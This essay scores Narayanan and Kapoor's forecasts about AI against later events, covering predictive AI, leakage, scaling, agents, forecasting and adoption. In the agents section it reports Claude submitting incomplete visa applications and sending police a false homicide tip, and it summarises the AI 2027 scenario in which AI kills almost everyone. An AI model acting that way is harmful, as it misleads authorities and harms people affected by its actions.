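# Narayanan and Kapoor on AI: their predictions from "AI Snake Oil" to "AI as Normal Technology", checked against events

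## From AI snake oil to normal technology, 2019 to 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists associated with Princeton University who write about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. Narayanan is a professor who became director of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a software engineer at Facebook before becoming Narayanan's doctoral student, according to VentureBeat. Their collaboration grew out of Limits to Prediction, a course that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik in autumn 2020 and that Kapoor took. They later described how it began in their joint newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They published a book of the same name in 2024 and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025.

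Much of their work depends on the distinction between predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI forecasts what will happen to a person, such as whether they will reoffend or fall ill, so that someone can base a decision on the forecast. Generative AI produces text, images or code, as ChatGPT does. Many of their claims carry a date and can be checked against later events. A claim can be borne out, failed, open if its time has not yet come, or too vague to score if no event could clearly count for or against it.

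### The 2019 talk and the Fragile Families Challenge

On 19 November 2019 Narayanan posted the slides of a talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, online. People downloaded them tens of thousands of times, and his tweets about them drew 2 million views, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. Narayanan claimed in the talk that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work". His opening example was hiring software that scored applicants on their body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, ignoring what they said. He called it an elaborate random number generator. He argued that such products sold because some AI technologies had made real progress and companies put the same label on unrelated tools.

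In the talk, Narayanan sorted AI applications into three classes. Perception includes recognising a face, identifying a song and reading a medical scan. These tasks have a correct answer, and he expected AI to keep getting better at finding it. Automated judgment includes spam filtering, essay grading and detecting hate speech. Reasonable people disagree about the right answer in these tasks, so he expected AI to improve but never be perfect. Predicting social outcomes includes forecasting who will reoffend, who will do well in a job and which children are at risk. Narayanan called this class "fundamentally dubious", because the event has not happened yet and no amount of data can reveal it.

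His main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik and others ran in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan co-authored, reported the full results. The contest used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children and visited homes, collecting 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families, used them to build models, and submitted predictions for the rest. The organisers received valid entries from 160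 teams.

They scored each entry by how far it improved on guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the training average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. It used four variables, three about the mother when the child was born and one measuring the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The entries' predictions were closer to each other than the best of them were to the actual outcomes, so one weak team or one badly chosen method can't explain the low scores.

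The result is narrower than the unqualified claim on Narayanan's closing slide that AI "can't predict social outcomes". Salganik and colleagues cautioned that it covered six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people, and that predictability probably differs elsewhere. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy.

Narayanan's more careful central claim was that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than manual scoring with a few features. He called this falsifiable and offered to change his mind. His second case was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS used 137 features and was right 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of prior offences was right 67% of the time.

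### Leakage, from a hospital alarm to civil war

Many published models have excellent measured accuracy, which seems to conflict with the claim that prediction is hard. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of this accuracy to leakage, an error in which a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use, making its measured accuracy too high.

Their standard example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do that when they already suspect an infection, so in historical records the prescription was itself a sign of sepsis. On a ward, the input doesn't help, because the doctor either has not prescribed antibiotics yet or already suspects an infection. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan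 and Kapoor wrote that the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and swamped physicians with false alerts. Epic had claimed in its information sheet that the model could tell a patient with sepsis from one without at least 76% of the time. Healthcare Innovation reported that outside researchers measured 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The two then looked for the same error in research. Their July 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), collected 20 reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in 329 papers using machine learning (ML). The journal version (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) listed 22 reviews from 17 fields, covering 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on a Princeton University page of the same name had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The paper count probably fell in the journal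 version because of corrections to individual entries. The preprint counted 62 affected papers in one radiology review, and the later list counts 16. None of these totals gives an error rate for science, because the pair collected reviews that had already found problems. They present the figures as a lower bound.

Some of the errors are elementary, such as testing a model on the data it was trained on. Others take knowledge of the subject to spot. One study predicted high blood pressure using data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images from the same patients in both the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that, to catch such cases, researchers answer 21 questions about their data and publish the answers with the paper.

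Narayanan and Kapoor examined the effect of leakage most closely in civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on held-out data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models performed better. In three of them, the researchers had filled in missing values incorrectly, which let information from the test data reach the model. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

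With the errors corrected, the advantage vanished in three papers and shrank in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01 in area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. This tested the 2019 claim on a subject the talk had not covered, and the claim held there. Narayanan ran the test himself, though anyone can rerun it from the published code.

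### ChatGPT and the bar exam

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within days Narayanan and Kapoor called it a "bullshit generator" in their newsletter, now named AI as Normal Technology. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. OpenAI had trained the model to produce plausible text, so a user who did not already know the answer could not tell when the model was wrong.

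The same post listed three kinds of task for which such models were already useful: tasks where users can check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program; tasks where truth does not matter, such as writing fiction; and translation, where the training data contains a source of truth because the web has the same pages in several languages. All this was a fair description of the models available that week.

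Their expectations for later were less accurate. They suspected that legitimate uses would stay fairly limited unless accuracy improved. Accuracy did improve, so that forecast is hard to fault. They also wrote that it was "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life for learning, search or conversation. Read strictly, that sentence only expresses uncertainty, but most readers would have taken it as a forecast, and the forecast failed. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cited a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although most used it infrequently. In September 2025 they listed the prevalence of AI companions, a conversational use of the kind they had doubted, among the effects that had surprised most observers.

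OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023, with a reported score in the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass. One of the pair's two objections in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* was contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test questions during training. The researcher Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan found that it regularly solved easy problems dated before 5 September 2021 but none dated after 12 September, which matches the end of its training data. OpenAI's check for contamination looked for exact matches of 50-character strings, so it would have missed a question with the names and numbers changed.

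This was strong evidence about GPT-4 and coding. It did little to explain the bar exam result, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had probably used a new exam. A commenter also reported that GPT-4 correctly answered a reworded business-school question that had fooled the older ChatGPT model, so one of the post's signs of memorisation was already out of date.

The other objection is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. It has held up better because it does not depend on any particular model. The bar exam emphasizes knowledge of legal rules, which language models recall easily, and gives little weight to a lawyer's practical skills. People who know the rules usually have some of those skills too, but a model may not. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted studies of professionals doing real work with AI tools. They called the idea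 that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched", but they were judging the product of March 2023 and did not say when that might change. By April 2025 they were reporting substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, but still said that most professionals gained only modest help.

### The book, and predictive AI since

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable", found the products immature and prone to misuse, and were cautiously optimistic about the long run. They regarded predictive AI as far worse. In AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, they named a tool that predicts which students will drop out of college, an Allegheny County tool that predicts which children are at risk of maltreatment, and HireVue's job assessments. They thought many such tools "don't work and perhaps will never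 work", a claim that the word "perhaps" makes too vague to score.

The book drew on an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, in which Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or future. Most of the tools used regression on a small set of hand-picked inputs, which fits the argument that simple formulas do about as well as complex ones. It also means that the failures of tools in use are weak evidence about what newer methods could achieve.

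Narayanan went further in an interview for Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023), saying that AI's ability to predict the future "is not improving". One check on this claim is Epic's model for predicting sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) reports that external tests of the first version gave AUC values from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic then rebuilt the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, according to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026), researchers tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and measured AUC values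 between 0.82 and 0.92.

There was a gain, but its size is uncertain because the studies differ in their hospitals and methods. Taken literally, Narayanan's statement was wrong for this task. But false alarms remained a problem. The same researchers found that few alerts were correct and that the burden on staff was high, which can happen even with a good AUC when the illness is uncommon. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model catches 24 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 970. Only about one in five of its 121 alerts is correct.

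The repair also complicates the pair's explanation of the original failure, which they blamed on errors that are hard to catch in complex models with unconstrained inputs. The first version was a form of regression, and the more accurate second version is a large set of decision trees, a more complex method, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The choice of inputs and the use of local data seem likelier explanations than complexity. The 2019 claim about social outcomes is unaffected, because sepsis is already developing in the body when the alarm sounds and blood tests can detect signs of it, while there is no comparable sign of an eviction six years away.

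### Whether AI could slow science

In *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their worry about faulty research to science as a whole. They began by noting that the annual number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. In 1970, for example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes had appeared in the preceding 20 years, and by 2015 the figure was 50%. They conceded that every such measure has flaws, and that one rates AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as not disruptive.

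They expected AI to widen the gap, for several reasons. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when many more are published, attention shifts towards work that is already famous. They also expected errors to multiply, because few scientists test their code and peer reviewers seldom look at it. Accurate predictions can also keep a wrong theory in use, as when astronomers kept adding small circles to planetary orbits to preserve the Earth-centred model. And a solution that nobody understands may leave a field with fewer people able to build on it.

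A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discussed systems much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI company leaders it responded to were talking about far more capable ones. This is a strong objection to the point about errors, because a good enough system could both write code and check it, and Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed such tools in the essay. It is a weaker objection to the point about attention, which holds as long as human scientists decide what to read and build on.

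Later research, described in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, found that scientists who use AI tend to publish more papers, receive more citations and get promoted faster, but that AI use is also associated with a narrower range of questions across science as a whole. These findings are consistent with the essay, but they are correlations, and a narrower range of questions doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast is too vague to score because they set no date and acknowledged that there is no agreed measure of progress.

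### The normal technology thesis and its rival

By April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor had turned from particular products to the course of AI as a whole. They presented their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present-day AI is a tool that people can and should control. The prediction is that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. The prescription is that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They offered the prediction as their median outcome, without probabilities, and said they had tried to include forecasts that could show whether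 AI was behaving as they expected.

Five months later they renamed the newsletter after the essay and restated the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) described its core as a causal chain in which AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to intervene along the way. They called this a very weak claim that many readers found almost tautological, and wrote that the core did not include any specific impact. This makes the thesis easier to accept but harder to test, because events can count against the forecast that change will take decades but hardly against the observation that deployment comes after development.

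The best-known rival view is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in the same month as the essay. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, each generation speeds up the next, and by the end of that year the leading company has an AI far beyond human ability. In one of its two endings, companies and governments race ahead and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down enough to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in the organisations and laws around it, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They call a set of predictions that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a podcast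 discussion with one of them.

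## How capable AI would become

The normal technology thesis doesn't depend on a limit to what AI can do, but Narayanan and Kapoor have made many claims about such limits, some before the thesis had a name. Events have tested several of them.

### Scaling

*AI scaling myths*, published in AI Snake Oil in June 2024, disputed a popular forecast that ever larger language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), sometimes defined as AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power, would lead to AGI. Researchers had found that as all three grow, a model's perplexity falls along a smooth curve. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure as if it were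 choosing among ten equally likely words. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that users care about what a model can do, and that no known law links new abilities to perplexity.

They also thought that good training data was running short. YouTube holds 150 billion minutes of video, but they estimated that transcribing all of it would yield far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) Meta had used to train Llama 3. They doubted that text written by models could make up the difference. Self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself, had worked for the board game Go. They thought it might also work for coding, but expected such domains to be exceptions. They concluded that developers might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left" or might already be done, which is too vague to score.

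Six months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Is AI progress slowing down?* with Benedikt Ströbl. They wrote that companies had believed in continued scaling until a month earlier, when three news reports in quick succession cast doubt on it. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, summed up the new industry view as scaling being dead and inference scaling being the way forward. In inference scaling, a model does more computing while it works on an answer. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl thought it was too early to declare scaling dead. They expected inference scaling to bring quick gains in some domains and little in others. This attention to inference was a change from June, when the argument had been almost entirely about training.

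Progress did not slow down. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, two months before *AI scaling myths* appeared, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of models trained to reason through problems step by step.

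In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more detail on the causes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included figures on the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). One reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most". Kaplan credits better algorithms for much of the progress, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

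Kaplan's figures support the point about perplexity. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity, measured before later training), yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for getting things right. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different text.

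Perplexity has nonetheless become more important to developers than the 2024 essay suggested. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure for safety limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate for one such measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that researchers were turning from larger datasets to better ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the value of that shift by training small models with each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's threshold, so the relative gains may be different for the largest models.

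The essay was therefore right that scale was only one source of progress and that data quality would matter, but it was a poor guide to the pace of progress. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is similar to an approach Narayanan and Kapoor had called promising for code, brought large gains without a matching improvement in perplexity. Their claim about scaling alone is now hard to test because every leading company also uses other methods.

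### Agents and reliability

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacle to useful agents is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do sometimes and what it does dependably. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in harder conditions and that driving produced better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not speed up the loop without risking lives.

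Tests of agents can hide the gap. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors took up this problem in *AI agents that matter*, a paper they announced in AI Snake Oil in July 2024. Developers often reported only an agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it solved. But anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts. Suppose a model solves a programming task 70% of the time, each attempt is independent, and an automatic test always detects a wrong answer. Allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to

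1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

and costs 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 runs per task on average, because most tasks need only one. A complicated agent that also reaches 97% but uses ten runs per task has added nothing except expense. The paper's authors found that simple baselines of this kind could match complex agents on a set of programming problems, so they asked researchers to report accuracy and cost together.

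Retrying helps only when something can catch the mistake. An agent that books the wrong flight may not get a second attempt. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 authors, including Kokotajlo, said they would not be "that surprised" if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. By "reliably" they meant as reliably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book London by accident or lie about having made the booking.

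The statement is about surprise, so neither outcome could prove it wrong, and it is too vague to score. Events in 2026 show why they hesitated. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the video game Pokémon Red, in about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In October, Anthropic said that Claude had, without anyone intending it, submitted incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). These incidents don't establish a failure rate, but they fit the forecasters' worry that a system can do well on average and still make errors that no competent person would make.

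### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim about the limits of AI rests on what they call irreducible error. Some events are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster will often be wrong. They think trained people are already close to that limit in several fields, which would leave AI little room to do better. In April 2025 they named two such fields, predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

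A common way of scoring forecasts makes the argument precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Skill can reduce only part of a forecaster's expected error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and still expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so even a perfect machine could improve on that person by only 0.01.

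The argument's weak point is the idea of a true probability. Someone who has read the local newspapers would estimate the chance that a government falls next month differently from someone who hasn't, so the limit on accuracy depends on how much the forecaster knows. A system that finds and combines more information could reduce error that had looked irreducible. Nobody knows by how much, so experiments are more useful here than argument.

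The closest test of the prediction comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gave the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where a negative number means the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
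|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made up nearly all of a large deficit in about a year. The summer result was effectively a tie, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Even in spring the uncertainty was wide, with Metaculus giving a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Still, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in summer.

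The Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines and is decided on about fifty questions. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot was leading on 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), and AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). This was the first time an AI had won. Because the field is large and the questions are few, the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled, so the victory is weaker evidence about the prediction than the tie with the professional team.

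A third comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and relied on a statistical extrapolation from them.

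Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It argued that if an AI's forecasts are anchored to market prices, they will move whenever the market does, including when the market overreacts to news. It also said that language models had not equaled superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it acknowledged that the sample was small. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion, while de Neufville has an interest on the other side because he works with an AI forecasting company. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

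The forecasting prediction remains open as worded, because it has no deadline and AI would have to meaningfully outperform human forecasters, not just tie with them, to refute it. The tests also mix geopolitics with finance and other subjects. Astral Codex Ten, whose author usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, called the prediction "a great test case" and expected a decisive answer within two years. If AI scores levelled off near those of the best humans, that would support the claim that the remaining error is irreducible, while scores that kept rising would count heavily against it. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is happening. Even if AI only equals human skill, more people can afford a good forecast. One system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources.

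Evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret because participants in many experiments have little to lose by being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. A fair test would put something people value at stake and compare the AI with skilled human persuaders. An AI that talked people out of their savings would refute the prediction only if it did meaningfully better than a practised fraudster. This prediction also has no deadline and remains open.

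### Benchmarks and new science

Joint forecasts with the AI 2027 team went further on benchmarks. Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because they called this only possible, they would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen, and the date has not yet come. The two groups disagree about what such scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, so they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team regards some benchmarks, particularly those built from AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

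The group made a firmer forecast about science, expecting that in early 2029 the world would "probably still look basically like it does today" and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. That date is more than two years away, but AI's work in mathematics has already cast doubt on the forecast.

In June 2026, the best AI model solved six of ten previously unseen problems in a test called First Proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. By August, de Neufville was writing that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics. He had earlier doubted that they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge on their own, but these results changed his mind.

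When a model solves an open problem, it cannot simply have copied the solution from its training data. Such solutions are therefore evidence against the view, which Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards in 2024, that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training. These solutions don't settle the 2029 forecast, which depends on the word "independently", because people can guide such work in many ways, from setting the problem to supplying the central idea. Mathematics is also unusual among the sciences because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof. The forecast is still open, but it now depends much more on how much people guide AI than on whether AI can help find something new.

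### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI automating AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may be possible. They expect AI's share of AI development to rise gradually, with no single moment of takeoff. They say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

Both sides agree about what happens while the automation is incomplete. The remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by

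1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI did 70% of the work instantly, research would go only 3.3 times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the other 30%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If coding were half of their work and now went eight times faster, they would work about 1.8 times faster overall. Even that estimate assumes that progress grows in proportion to the amount of code.

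The disagreement is about what happens as the human share of the work approaches zero. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that some of the remaining work lies outside the laboratory. A system learns to do a job well partly by doing it, and organisations cannot speed up the years of experience with patients, customers or traffic that this takes. On this view, strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, at least as well, faster and more cheaply, requires real-world feedback, which limits how quickly it can be developed.

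The need for real-world experience limits AI less if systems can learn more from each example, a property called data efficiency. A person learns to drive in a few dozen hours, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may be due more to how current systems learn than to any limit set by the world. AI 2027 defines strong AGI as able to learn and adapt at least as well as top humans. If automated research produced such a system, it would need far less real-world experience than today's models do. A reader of the joint essay added that deployed AI systems and sensors already supply a great deal of feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that there may be no single breakthrough that makes learning efficient everywhere. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

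The three AI 2027 authors who later joined the common-ground essay have pushed back their forecasts for strong AGI. Their median dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by November.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. It describes its own work as moving from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that hand hours of work to other agents, which fits the gradual path that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reported that gains on measures of capability did not speed up to match, and that researchers disagree about why. Other bottlenecks may have absorbed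 the gain, as the normal technology view would suggest, or the benefits may not have shown up in finished models yet.

METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's staff remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders cannot yet check which side's account of the bottlenecks it supports.

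## How fast AI would spread

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of a transformation lasting decades depends more on how quickly people adopt AI than on what it can do. They say the forecast would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Surveys of AI use now cover about two years, which is long enough to check the essay's figures but a short time for testing a forecast about decades.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

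In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society as people and firms adopt them. Methods can advance suddenly, but an advance has little economic effect until it is built into products and people use them.

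Different obstacles slow each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did in the decades when they neglected neural networks. Innovation slows because much of what organisations know is unwritten, so a model cannot learn it from documents. Developers may have to study each industry, or even each organisation, separately to learn how people do a job there, and privacy rules can stop them pooling what they find. Other useful knowledge doesn't exist yet, and acquiring it can take experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, which societies probably won't let anyone scale up quickly.

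Regulators and cautious buyers slow the diffusion of AI where errors can do serious harm, as in hospitals, where the sepsis tool failed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that slow diffusion would "continue to be the norm" in such work. Elsewhere, people need time to change their habits, and firms may have to redesign work before they benefit from a new tool. Slow diffusion also slows innovation, because developers learn from users how to improve a product.

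Their main historical case is electrification, which Paul A. David had analysed. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power saw no large gains in efficiency until they rearranged whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

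The case is good evidence that having access to a technology is different from benefiting from it. It is weaker evidence about how long the benefits take, because factory owners had to alter buildings and machinery, while an office worker can start using a chatbot in a browser.

### The work-hours calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey to show how far use lagged behind access. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that 39.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, which the essay rounded to 40%. The survey also asked how often people used it at work and for how long. The answers came in bands, so the economists could only calculate a range for the share of work hours assisted by AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) describes this method. For example, someone who uses AI for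 15 to 59 minutes of each eight-hour workday uses it for between 3% and 12% of their work hours.

Across all workers, including those who never used AI, the range was 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The effect on productivity is roughly

share of work hours assisted × productivity gain during those hours

With an assumed gain of 25%, this gives 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The 25% was the median of five randomised studies, and Bick and colleagues warned that results from small studies may not hold across the economy.

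Comparing the essay's 40% with the 62% of adults who used generative AI in May 2026 would exaggerate the growth, because the economists later changed the order of the survey questions and revised the 2024 results upwards. The table below separates the original figures from the revised series. The revised series comes from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The productivity row applies the same 25% throughout.

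| Measure | August 2024, as first published | Second half of 2024, revised | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults using generative AI | 39% | 45% | 62% |
| Workers using it for their jobs | 28% | 33% | 45% |
| Work hours assisted | 0.5–3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Implied productivity gain, in percentage points | 0.125–0.875 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | – | 1.6% | 2.2% |

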